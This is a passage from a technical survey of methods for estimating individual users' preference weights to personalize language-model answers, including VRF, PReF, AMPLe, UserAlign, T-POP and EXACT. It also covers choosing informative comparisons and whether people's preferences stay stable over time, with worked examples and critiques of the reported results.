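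For example, suppose the predictions for one existing user give the newcomer's three choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and those for another give each choice 0.5. Multiplying each user's three probabilities gives 0.504 for the first and 0.125 for the second. With CoPL's temperature set to 1, the first user gets a weight of 0.80 and the second 0.20. This is the same as using Bayes' rule to infer which existing user the newcomer resembles.

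With four types of simulated user and 16 choices from each, CoPL correctly predicted 61.6% of new users' choices, compared with 55.7% for a shared reward model. Fitting the new user's description to their choices alone gave 59.2%, and an unweighted average of similar users gave 59.9%. This is good evidence that borrowing from similar users can beat individual fitting, but the simulation favors borrowing because thousands of existing users share each new user's exact tastes. CoPL also needs overlap between users' answers, and PRISM has almost none.

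*CARD* infers preferences from a user's past writing and doesn't require recorded choices. It groups users by their writing and trains a small adapter, a set of added parameters, for each group, so users share a language model only with others in their group. The adapted model then generates responses to prompts the user has already answered, and CARD treats the user's text as preferred to the model's. From these pairs it learns 128 numbers per user, which adjust next-token scores during decoding.

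On a headline-writing test, CARD scored 0.218 for word overlap with the user's own headline, compared with 0.146 without personalization. With only five past texts, it scored about 0.216. Removing the personal numbers cut the score to 0.148, while removing the group adapters cut it only to 0.207. The adapters made more difference in human judgments than in this score. On a tweet-paraphrasing task, long histories lowered the score, which the paper attributes to irrelevant texts.

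### VRF: a distribution for each user

Most of these estimates are single points, with no indication of how far to trust them. Lee and colleagues' method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), combines an encoder like VPL's with shared reference points like PAL's prototypes, and still produces weights for an ordinary weighted sum. It estimates them in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each past choice into a Gaussian, with a location for the preference and a variance for its uncertainty.
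2. VRF pools these into one Gaussian for the user, counting more certain choices more heavily.
3. It compares the user's Gaussian with a small set of shared Gaussians, called bases, and converts the distances into preference weights.

The pooling uses precision, which is one divided by the variance:

pooled location = sum of (location × precision) ÷ sum of precisions

pooled variance = 1 ÷ sum of precisions

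The real Gaussians have 64 coordinates, but this example uses one, where 1 stands for brevity and −1 for warmth. Suppose a user makes a clear choice with location 1 and variance 0.25, and an ambiguous one with location −1 and variance 1. Their precisions are 4 and 1, so the pooled location is (4 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6 and the pooled variance is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. A plain average of the two locations would be 0, midway between brevity and warmth.

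Each basis corresponds to one reward dimension, and PRISM worked best with 12. The squared distance to a basis adds the squared difference in location to the squared difference in standard deviation, averaged over the coordinates. Nearer bases get larger weights:

weight ∝ exp(−squared distance ÷ temperature)

Suppose there are two bases, brevity at 1 and warmth at −1, with the same standard deviation as the user. Their squared distances from the user are 0.16 and 2.56. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.92 for brevity and 0.08 for warmth.

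During training, VRF also discounts predictions when a user's reward dimensions disagree. Say one dimension favours an answer by 3, another opposes it by 1, and both have a weight of 0.5. The weighted gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing the answer. VRF first computes the weighted variance of the two gaps, which is 4 here, and shrinks the total:

discounted gap = weighted gap ÷ √(1 + π × variance ÷ 8)

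The gap falls to 0.62 and the probability to 65%. Such pairs then have less effect on training. Replacing this rule with the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 92.6% on the most varied PersonalLLM users.

VRF's pooling formula shrinks the variance of its user estimate with every added choice, even one that contradicts the rest. If all the bases have the same standard deviation, the user's variance cancels out of the weights, so two users with the same mean get the same weights however uncertain each estimate is. The discount in training also doesn't separate doubt about a user from a settled, equal preference for two qualities.

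Lee and colleagues tested VRF on new PRISM users with one, three, five, seven and nine choices each. VRF was the most accurate method at every number of choices. Its lead over PAL, the runner-up, was largest with one choice, at 1.9 percentage points. One choice reveals little about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from better predictions of what people in general prefer.

The improvement in calibration was larger. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the choices it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. On PRISM it was 0.084 for a shared reward model and 0.027 for VRF. It also fell on PersonalLLM. On the summaries data it fell with 100 training choices per person but rose slightly with 150, from 0.116 to 0.122. Dividing all of a shared model's rewards by a constant would also make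 its predictions less extreme, and the comparison doesn't show whether this simpler correction would work as well.

VRF estimated one user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 for PAL, LoRe and PReF, which run an optimizer for each new user. None of these delays would be noticeable for a single user, but for a million users, VRF would take about ten minutes and the others a day or more. These times exclude the language model's pass over each user's past choices.

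### How many choices each method needs

No experiment compares all these estimators across the full range of data, but the results suggest a rough guide:

| Choices from the user | Suitable estimate | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shared reward model or the average user's weights | Ignores individual tastes |
| 1 to 10 | VRF, or CoPL if other users have judged the same answers | Makes an unusual user look typical |
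| 10 to 100 | Penalized logistic regression on a few dimensions, or Drift if only named attributes are available | Overlapping or badly scaled scores |
| Several hundred or more | Logistic regression with a lighter influence from the penalty, or the user's own reward model | Includes old choices that no longer apply |

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on simulated users with 5, 10 and 20 choices. PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%. VPL's encoder stopped improving after ten choices, while PReF's fitted weights continued to improve. The paper describes these figures both as win rates and as a measure of prediction.

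When individual fitting becomes worthwhile depends heavily on the data and the reward dimensions. In Lee and colleagues' tests, with nine choices from each new PersonalLLM user, PReF predicted 81% of choices, while a shared reward model predicted about 90%. A developer should therefore keep the shared model as a fallback until a user's own weights predict that user's choices more accurately.

### Signs of a wrong estimate

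The most direct way to check the estimated weights is to leave some of the user's choices out of the fit and see whether the weights predict them. The weights should predict these choices better than a shared reward model or another user's weights do. If they do better than chance but no better than the shared model, they have probably captured only what everyone likes.

Unstable weights are another warning sign. In the example with four choices for and one against, removing the dissenting choice raises the weight from 0.68 to 1.04. If one choice can change a weight that much, it is too early to steer strongly. Large weights of opposite sign on similar attributes, such as "emotional" and "empathetic", usually mean the regression is fitting small differences between two nearly identical scores.

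The model's answers can also reveal mistakes. Weights that are too small produce answers much like everyone else's, while weights that are too large exaggerate a quality the user only mildly likes. An unwanted quality in the answers, such as added emotion, suggests that two scores overlap.

Testing an estimator on a single user's held-out choices is often inconclusive. With ten held-out choices and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, far more than the differences between most of these estimation methods. A developer can compare estimators reliably only by combining results from many users.

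## Choosing which comparisons to ask a new user

A new user has no past choices to learn from, so the system has to ask for some. The user has to spend time reading two answers for each comparison, and a well-chosen comparison can reveal far more than a random one.

### What an answer is worth

Many randomly chosen pairs of answers provide little information about a user's weights. Some contrast a good answer with a bad one, and everyone picks the good one. Others repeat a trade-off that earlier choices have settled. If two answers score almost the same on every reward dimension, the user's choice is close to random whatever their weights are.

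The usual measure of a question's value is how much its answer should narrow the possible weights:

value of a question = uncertainty about the weights now − expected uncertainty after the answer

Suppose four sets of weights are equally plausible. If all four predict the same choice, the user's answer can't narrow them down, but if they split evenly between the two choices, a reliable answer rules out half of them.

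In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a choice is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks the first answer. This product is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so a predictable choice provides about a fifth as much information as an even one with the same score differences. The information also depends on the score differences themselves. A user is equally likely to pick either of two identical answers, but the choice provides no information about their preferences.

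### PReF: asking where the estimate is weakest

PReF starts with a random pair. After each choice, it re-estimates the weights with penalized logistic regression, then computes a matrix that records how much the choices so far reveal about each direction in the space of weights:

information = penalty × identity matrix + sum over past choices of p × (1 − p) × difference × differenceᵀ

Here "difference" is the list of score differences between the two answers, and multiplying it by its transpose gives a square matrix. The inverse of the information matrix measures the remaining uncertainty. PReF finds the direction of greatest uncertainty, which is the top eigenvector of the inverse, and next asks the user to compare two answers whose score differences lie along it.

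In the sore knee example, the score differences were (1.5, −1) for brevity and warmth, and choosing the briefer answer once gave weights of (0.43, −0.28) with a penalty of 1. Under these weights, that choice has a probability of 72%, so p × (1 − p) is about 0.2. The information matrix has 1.46 and 1.20 on its diagonal and −0.31 off it. Its inverse gives a variance of 0.60 along the direction the question tested and 1.00 along the perpendicular direction, (0.55, 0.83), which means more brevity and more warmth together.

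PReF then steers the frozen model to write two answers, one aimed at half of this direction, (0.28, 0.42), and the other at its negative, (−0.28, −0.42). The first should be a little briefer and warmer than usual, and the second a little longer and colder.

A user with true weights of (0.8, 0.2) picks the briefer, warmer answer 65% of the time. That choice moves the estimate to (0.65, 0.05), which corrects the false impression that the user dislikes warmth. It also lowers the variance in the tested direction from 1.00 to 0.81. Another question with the same trade-off as the first would have left that variance at 1.00.

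In a test with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The rule is based only on uncertainty about the weights, so it can pick a question whose answer the current estimate already predicts.

The method's theoretical guarantee is weak. It gives a region around the estimate that should contain the true weights with high probability. The tightest known region for logistic regression is impractical to search because the information matrix changes with every candidate set of weights. PReF instead uses the matrix at the current estimate, which makes the region's radius grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The extra factor is about 7 with two dimensions and 400 with six. In the paper's proof, the exponent also grows with the number of questions asked.

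This doesn't affect which question PReF picks, because the radius multiplies every pair's uncertainty by the same amount. But it makes the region far too large for a developer to use in deciding when to stop asking.

### AMPLe: a binary search over weights

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Lee and Ok, 2024) assumes that the reward dimensions already exist and have names. Its method, AMPLe, requires weights that are non-negative and add up to one. It starts with every possible set of weights equally likely and updates their probabilities after each choice the user makes.

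AMPLe uses a deliberately crude update. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by 1 − γ if that set predicts the user's choice and by γ if it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The number γ, between 0 and 0.5, allows for mistakes. For the next question, AMPLe looks for a pair whose two possible choices are as close as possible to equally likely, so that either choice counts against sets of weights holding about half of the total probability.

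With two dimensions, the weight on brevity determines the weight on warmth, so the procedure is like guessing a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.2, and one answer in the first pair is briefer by 1 and colder by 1. A user prefers that answer if their brevity weight is above 0.5. If they pick it, the upper half of the range gets 80% of the probability and the lower half gets 20%.

Now 0.69 splits the probability evenly, so the next pair might include an answer that is briefer by 1 but colder by 2.2. If the user rejects that answer, the range from 0.5 to 0.69 has a probability of 48%, although it covers less than a fifth of the possible values. If γ were 0, a single mistaken choice would permanently rule out the true weights.

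Oh and colleagues use this step-shaped update because the ordinary Bradley-Terry update can settle on the wrong weights. In their example, a user has weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and always picks the answer those weights favour. Nearly all the questions offer two answers that differ only on the first quality, so the user picks the better one, which gives no information about the trade-off between the two qualities. But in the Bradley-Terry formula, a larger first weight makes each of these choices more probable, and because the weights must add up to one, the estimate drifts to (1, 0). With the step-shaped update, these choices don't affect the estimate, and a rarer question that does involve a trade-off puts the first weight below 0.2.

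The failure depends on fixing the total of the weights while assuming a noisier user than the real one. In a penalized regression like PReF's, the weights can grow to reflect a consistent user. With enough answers to the same questions, the regression would give the two qualities shares of about 0.17 and 0.83, close to the true shares.

AMPLe's experiments used simulated users, with three or four dimensions and a pool of 1,000 possible pairs for each prompt. In a summarization task, about 23% of the simulated answers contradicted the user's own weights. The table gives the percentage of choices that the estimated weights predicted wrongly in that task:

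| | 10 questions | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions, modified update (AMPLe) | 8.7 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Random questions, modified update | 21.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Chosen questions, ordinary update | 24.3 | 25.7 | 6.4 |
| Random questions, ordinary update | 14.1 | 13.2 | 12.4 |

Selecting questions made the results worse at first when combined with the standard update, so a developer who adds question selection to an existing estimator should test the two together. In simulated comparisons after ten questions, responses based on AMPLe's weights beat those from the other three methods 76% to 84% of the time. With four dimensions, the estimates settled within 20 questions for perfectly consistent users and within 40 for users who answered about 10% of questions wrongly.

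For their main tests, Oh and colleagues chose true weights that many of the available questions could distinguish from nearby weights, which makes differences between the methods easier to see. AMPLe also had the lowest errors when they tried true weights from across the whole range. It did worse when the prompt changed from question to question, as it would in normal use, but it still did better than the other methods.

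One weakness of AMPLe's update is that it considers only which answer each set of weights favours, not how strongly. A pair of nearly identical answers can therefore look like an ideal question if it splits the probability evenly, even though a user would be guessing.

### UserAlign: the best answer in a fixed pool

UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), generates a pool of answers to one prompt and looks for the one the user likes best. It doesn't try to learn the weights precisely, since uncertainty about them doesn't matter if all the plausible weights favour the same answer.

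UserAlign describes each text answer with 64 numbers from an existing embedding model, and the user has an unknown weight on each number. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the weights to the choices so far and take the highest-scoring answer as the current favourite.
2. Among all the weights that are still possible, find the ones that put another answer furthest ahead of the favourite. That answer becomes the challenger.
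3. If the challenger's largest possible lead is no greater than a threshold ε, stop and return the favourite.
4. Otherwise, ask the user to choose between the two.

If ε is 0, questioning continues until no other answer in the pool scores higher than the favourite under any possible weights. If ε is 0.5, questioning can stop while another answer might still score up to 0.5 higher, a gap at which the user would prefer the better answer 62% of the time.

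UserAlign treats answers as free of noise, so after each choice it discards all weights inconsistent with that choice. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this is realistic for a short session about one task, in which people usually have clear and stable preferences. They also tested a version that allows for noise, but for every ε of 0.5 or below it reached the limit of 199 questions without finishing.

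GPT-4o-mini played the users in most of the experiments. The win rates are against the model's default answer:

| | Food | Travel | Mixed topics | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of pool | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Questions with ε = 0.5 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 5.0 | 34.1 |
| Win rate | 100% | 95% | 85% | 86% |
| Questions with ε = 0 | 19.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 49.3 |
| Win rate | 99% | 100% | 96% | 95% |

The query counts for ε = 0 are less impressive when compared with a simple knockout, where the winner of each comparison meets the next candidate. A knockout finds the best of 20 answers in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 in 39. UserAlign saves queries when a nearly optimal answer is acceptable or when the pool is too large for a knockout. With 1,000 food answers, UserAlign had a win rate of 87% after five questions and 97% after 20, compared with 72% and 83% for the same number of random questions.

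The simulated users also fit the method's assumption of noise-free choices unusually well. GPT-4o-mini simulated them at a temperature of zero, which makes its choices nearly repeatable.

Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 paid participants, half of whom followed their own tastes while the other half played a persona. In the first group, UserAlign's food answers beat the default 86% of the time after ten questions it had chosen, compared with 77% after ten random questions. For images, the figures after 20 questions were 82% and 79%. With 120 sessions per figure, either lead could be due to chance. Both methods did much better than picking an answer at random, which won 44% of the time for food and 42% for images. The results are fairly good evidence that asking real people questions helps, but weaker evidence that UserAlign's way of choosing the questions improves on random ones.

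### T-POP: learning during ordinary use

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects comparisons while the user asks whatever they want, without a separate round of questions. Each time, the user receives two answers and picks one. A small neural network learns the user's reward from these choices and steers the frozen model token by token. The method has no shared reward dimensions, so it produces no preference weights, and it starts from scratch for every user.

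The first answer is the system's best guess. For the second, the decoder adds a bonus to tokens that would make the pair more informative about the reward. The bonus measures how differently the two texts depend on the network's parameters, and is smaller for differences that earlier pairs have already tested. After each choice, the system retrains the network on the whole history, which it can do in the background.

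In the tests, GPT-4o made the choices based on a single attribute, such as "concise". Separate reward-model scores rose sharply over the first 20 choices and peaked between 40 and 60. In one test, the frozen model scored 0.39, and T-POP scored 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end. After 20 choices, T-POP scored 0.64 with the bonus and 0.51 without it, when the second answer was an ordinary random sample.

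However, Amulet, which received the preference in words, scored 0.67 in the same test. Across three frozen models, T-POP's average score was 14.7% higher than Amulet's, but their scores were almost equal on the Llama model. When a user can say "be concise", asking for dozens of comparisons may add little.

Qu and colleagues also reversed some of the choices at random to test how well T-POP tolerates mistakes. Reversing 30% lowered the final score only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they take as a sign of robustness. Reversing 50% leaves almost no information about the user in the choices, yet T-POP still scored 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward network. Because T-POP kept more than three quarters of its improvement over the untrained network, much of the improvement in this test may come from something other than learning the preference.

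### Weights for later, or one good answer now

These methods have different aims, so their question counts aren't directly comparable:

| | What it learns | Reusable for later prompts | Choices needed in tests | Effect of a mistaken choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Weights on learned dimensions | Yes | About 15 | Shifts the estimated weights |
| AMPLe | Weights on named dimensions | Yes | 20 to 40 | Makes the true weights less probable |
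| UserAlign | The best answer in a pool | No | 5 to 21 per text prompt | Can rule out the best answer |
| T-POP | The user's own reward model | Yes | 20 to 60 | Adds a misleading training example |

UserAlign runs a separate search for each prompt, so a user with ten prompts would make 100 comparisons at ten questions each, while PReF's 15 comparisons would cover all ten prompts. A separate search makes sense for something the user cares about a lot, such as a logo or a wedding speech. It also doesn't assume that a person makes the same trade-offs in every situation. Reusable weights are better for everyday questions, as long as the user's trade-offs do stay the same.

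UserAlign's stopping rule would be useful for weights too. A system could stop asking for comparisons once all the plausible weights produce nearly the same answers on a sample of typical prompts, even if the weights remain uncertain.

### The cost to the user

In UserAlign's sessions with real people, participants compared images or one-sentence food suggestions. Sessions lasted about seven and a half minutes on average, with 10 or 20 comparisons to learn from and three more to test the result, or about 25 seconds per comparison. At that rate, PReF's 15 questions would take about six minutes, but reading 15 pairs of 300-word answers, 9,000 words in all, would take more than half an hour.

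T-POP spreads the work of comparing answers over ordinary use, but the user has to read two answers to every question, one of which is generated partly to test what the user prefers. Generating the answers is also slow, taking 23 seconds per query compared with 11 for Amulet.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) adds up how far both displayed answers fall short of the best one available. If the best answer is worth 1 and the user sees answers worth 0.9 and 0.3, the total shortfall is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, however much the system learns from the choice. The paper's method picks two of six tutoring styles for each question and starts each new student from patterns learned from earlier students. In tests with simulated students, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable shortfall from showing random pairs.

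Another way to reduce the burden is to ask about qualities directly, for example whether the user wants worked examples. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from other users which preferences tend to occur together, so one reply also helps it predict preferences it hasn't asked about. With five questions, the system's responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Most of the improvement came from the learned patterns, and adapting each question to earlier replies saved only about one question. Direct questions are quick to answer, but they bring back the problem that people may not know what they want until they see it.

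The most informative pairs can also be unpleasant to read. In the PReF example, one of the two answers is meant to be longer and colder than usual, which few people would want. With learned dimensions, the most uncertain direction might be a combination of qualities that no sensible answer has, and steering hard toward it could produce strange text. T-POP limits this risk by considering only the 40 tokens the frozen model finds most likely. Raising the limit to 80 lowered the final score from 0.656 to 0.633, which Qu and colleagues attribute to less coherent text. AMPLe and UserAlign choose among existing answers, which keeps the pairs natural but limits the differences they can test to those in their pool.

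### When the user picks the wrong answer

Choosing the most informative comparisons makes users more likely to answer wrongly, because those comparisons are often close calls. People don't always make the same choice when asked to repeat a comparison, so a method has to tolerate some wrong answers.

In the PReF example, the user with weights of (0.8, 0.2) picks the longer, colder answer 35% of the time. That choice would move the estimate to (0.20, −0.62), which wrongly suggests a strong dislike of warmth. The direction this question tested would still be the most uncertain, so the next question would test it again and could correct the error. AMPLe recovers in a similar way if γ is higher than the user's error rate on every question, as its convergence proof requires. That rate can be close to 50% when two answers are nearly tied.

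A mistaken choice does more harm in UserAlign. Once the user rejects an answer, no remaining weights can rank it above the one that beat it, so a single mistake can eliminate the best answer in the pool. UserAlign can detect the mistake only if later choices contradict it, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When no weights fit all the choices, UserAlign uses its single best estimate. No challenger can rank above the favourite under that estimate, so the stopping rule ends the session immediately, even though another question would be most useful at that point.

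A "can't decide" button would prevent some of these errors, since a forced choice between two equally good answers looks like a real preference. Repeating one or two early comparisons would catch others but would add a few questions. The system should also ask about some randomly chosen pairs and leave those answers out of the estimate, so that they can be used to test the weights, because accuracy on deliberately difficult pairs doesn't reliably show how well the weights predict ordinary choices.

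## Checking whether inferred preferences last

Suppose a developer estimates a user's preference weights in January and again in March, and the two lists differ. The user may have changed their mind, but the lists could also differ because each estimate came from too few choices, the user answers inconsistently, or the March prompts were of a different kind. Dropping the January choices makes sense only if the user changed their mind.

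### Comparing two estimates

Comparing the choices that two sets of weights predict is more reliable than comparing the weights themselves, because very different weights can predict the same choices. The test is to apply both sets to the same pairs of answers and count how often they predict the same choice. The pairs should be ones the user might really see, such as two ordinary answers from the frozen model to a typical prompt. The predicted probabilities also matter, because two sets of weights can predict the same choice with different confidence. In the sore knee example, weights of (0.8, 0.2) for brevity and warmth give answer A a 73% chance of being chosen, while weights of (0.5, 0.5) give it 56%, which is close to even.

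High agreement can also come from tastes that everyone shares. If the user's January and March weights agree on 85% of pairs, but the January weights agree with a stranger's on 84%, the user's weights contain little personal information.

Each of the four explanations needs its own test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few choices | Split one month's choices at random, fit weights to each half and compare predictions | The halves disagree, but less so as choices are added |
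| Noisy answers | Show the same pairs again soon afterwards | The user often picks the other answer |
| A different kind of prompt | In the same month, fit weights to one topic and predict choices on another | Predictions are worse than within a topic, using equally many choices |
| A change of mind | Show the same pairs again weeks later | The user reverses more choices than after a short gap, mostly in one direction |

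The random split provides a baseline for the other comparisons. If two halves of the January data disagree on 25% of pairs, and a March sample the size of one half disagrees with each of them on 26%, there is no sign of change. An estimator's own uncertainty figure may not be enough to judge whether preferences have changed. For example, VRF's figure shrinks with every added choice, even one that contradicts earlier choices.

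The direction of the reversals helps to distinguish random inconsistency from a change in preferences. A user whose preferences are stable should switch to the shorter answer about as often as away from it. Suppose 17 of a user's 20 reversals favour the shorter answer. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time, so the user has probably come to value brevity more.

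### How often people agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured test-retest agreement on chatbot answers. Participants chose which of two answers they would rather receive to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer was written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

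Such inconsistency limits how well any method can predict a person's choices. Suppose someone has the same probability q of picking their usual favourite each time they see a pair, and the two choices are independent. The chance that they agree is:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 0.68 gives q = 0.8. The best possible predictor always predicts the usual favourite, so it is right 80% of the time.

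The limit is lower if some pairs are easier than others. In the extreme case, the person is certain about 36% of pairs and picks at random on the other 64%. They agree with themselves on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 68%. The best predictor is also right on all of the first group and half of the second, so it can't exceed 68%. In general, the ceiling on accuracy lies between two values:

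agreement ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

| Original judgment | Same answer preferred again | Agreement | Range for the accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59% to 71% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74% to 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68% to 80% |

These ranges assume that the two choices are independent and that the probabilities stay the same. People who remember their first choice may repeat it, which raises agreement without making the choice easier to predict. A change of mind during the three days lowers agreement, so a predictor fitted to one day's choices might do better on that day than the agreement suggests.

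The sample is also small. With 75 comparisons, the 68% agreement has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the upper limit on accuracy could be anywhere from 69% to 88%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since only ten people made the comparisons. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a repeat answered that way seems to count as a disagreement. If 8 of the 24 disagreements were of this kind, excluding them would leave agreement on 51 of 67 comparisons, or 76%, and the upper limit could be as high as 86%.

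The ceiling on accuracy can be higher than the agreement rate, though researchers sometimes treat them as the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% agreement rate. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) calls the 71.4% agreement between its expert annotators a practical upper bound for a model that scored 65.7%. By the formula above, the ceilings could be as high as 85% and 83%, so both models may have much more room to improve.

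The way a question is asked can cause further inconsistency. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of single answers from 1 to 7 and direct choices between pairs of the same answers. Across 500 pairs, the human ratings and choices disagreed 59% of the time, including cases where only one method produced a tie. When neither method produced a tie, they agreed about 66% of the time.

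Different people apparently did the rating and the choosing, so this doesn't measure test-retest agreement. But the two tasks also seem to draw attention to different qualities. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one, while people rating the answers separately marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. Weights fit to PRISM's ratings may therefore not predict direct choices equally well. A developer who collects ratings in January and choices in March could also mistake the effect of the new format for a change in users' preferences.

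### Changes over days and weeks

Better evidence on how preferences change over time comes from choices about kidney allocation rather than chatbot answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 choices and included the same six pairs twice.

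On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the choice involved more trade-offs. At a 20% rate, two answers to the same pair could differ about a third of the time, similar to the 32% in the chatbot study.

To look for changes in how people decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each person's choices in each session. They then compared the fitted models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for agreement by chance:

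corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each favour the first patient half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% becomes a corrected agreement of 0.70.

Corrected agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased (correlation −0.12). This is some evidence that preferences really changed, since a shortage of choices and noise should affect nearby and distant sessions about equally. But the effect is small, and noise seems to explain much more of the instability. People who answered the repeated pairs inconsistently also tended to have fitted models that changed from session to session (correlation 0.65).

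People who gave unstable answers were much harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants into four groups by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the highest possible accuracy is lower for people who answer inconsistently.

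The gap was only 5 points with a single model trained on everyone's choices. This pooled model made more errors than the personal models in every group, but the difference was about 11 points smaller for people with the least stable preferences than for those with the most stable. A developer could therefore use a few repeated comparisons to decide how much to rely on a user's own weights and how much on a shared reward model.

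For the least stable group, old choices also became less useful for prediction. In three of four tests, when personal models trained on one session predicted later sessions, their errors rose significantly with the number of questions since training. The increase was smaller for the other groups.

Even a consistent change can be hard to interpret. Participants with stable answers gradually relied more on the feature that mattered most to them. Their later choices are the better guide if they had worked out what they cared about, but the earlier ones are better if they had grown tired of weighing eight features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which happened from choices alone, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

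These results may not apply to chatbot answers. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and each pair came with a short list of relevant facts. Chatbot users have to notice differences in tone or detail while reading, which could make their choices noisier. Two weeks is also too short to show how preferences might change over months of use.

### Different prompts, different preferences

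A person can answer consistently and still have no single set of weights. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when they need one, and that the task and context influence the result. On this view, a person may have no general weight on brevity.

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) designed *EXACT* for users whose preferences depend on the prompt. It uses a list of 42 attributes modelled on Drift's and works in four steps:

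1. For each of the user's past choices, it looks for three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most increase the frozen model's log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.
2. It stores those attributes with the prompt.
3. When the user writes a new prompt, it finds the most similar past prompt, by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.
4. It adds the stored attributes to the new prompt, for example "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic", and the frozen model answers as usual.

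EXACT steers the model through its prompt and uses neither preference weights nor token-level rewards. It picks three attributes one after another, which takes 123 evaluations each time instead of the 11,480 needed to try every set of three. On a dataset of summaries, this shortcut achieved 90% to 97% of the best possible score.

Yu and colleagues argue against pooling choices from different topics, because a pooled estimate has an error that more data can't remove. Applied to a single preference weight, with equal noise in every choice, the argument compares two expected squared errors:

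pooled error = (topic's true weight − average true weight)² + variance of one choice ÷ number of all choices

separate error = variance of one choice ÷ number of choices on the topic

Suppose a user's brevity weight is 1 for travel questions and −1 for questions about bereavement, and the user makes ten choices on each topic. If an estimate from one choice has a variance of 4, a single weight estimated from all twenty choices has an expected squared error of 1 + 4 ÷ 20 = 1.2 on each topic. Estimating a separate weight for each topic reduces that error to 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. Even with unlimited choices, the single weight's error would not fall below 1, because its estimate would settle at 0, which is 1 away from both true weights.

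But pooling works better than estimating each topic separately when the topics differ less. If the true weights are 0.2 and −0.2, the pooled error is 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24, and the separate error is still 0.4. The paper's theorem excludes this case by assuming that topics are far apart and that each has enough examples.

The theorem is also less relevant to preferences than it appears. Its formal statement is about estimating the average numerical representation of prompts on a topic. It shows that a system can sort prompts into well-separated topics, but not that a user's preferences differ between them. The estimate averages over all the past prompts on a topic, while EXACT copies the attributes from a single one and so can't correct for a mistaken choice the user made on that prompt.

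On PRISM, with Llama-3.1-8B as the frozen model, EXACT correctly predicted 66.6% of choices and Drift 59.0%. EXACT also did better with two other frozen models. These figures are averages over three samples of 10 users each. Each user had about 20 pairs, with a fifth held back for testing, so each sample had roughly 40 test choices. Chance alone would typically move a sample's accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points, so the reported standard deviation of 1 point across EXACT's three samples is surprisingly small.

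The comparison with Drift doesn't isolate the effect of context, since the two methods also score attributes differently. In a more direct test on the summaries dataset, EXACT's accuracy with Llama was 65.1% when it retrieved attributes from a similar prompt and 57.4% when it used one set of attributes for every prompt. The other two models showed similar gaps. This supports the idea that context matters, although a single set of attributes is a weak substitute for weights fitted to all of a user's choices. Copying attributes from a randomly chosen past prompt would be a useful additional control.

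Yu and colleagues also give examples of users whose tastes seem to shift, such as one who preferred a detailed summary of one post and a short summary of another. But two choices aren't enough to tell a shift from noise. A user who prefers the shorter answer 80% of the time, whatever the topic, would still choose one shorter and one longer answer in 32% of such pairs. Evidence of a real shift would require the user to make the same kind of choice repeatedly within each topic.

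### When the system changes what it measures

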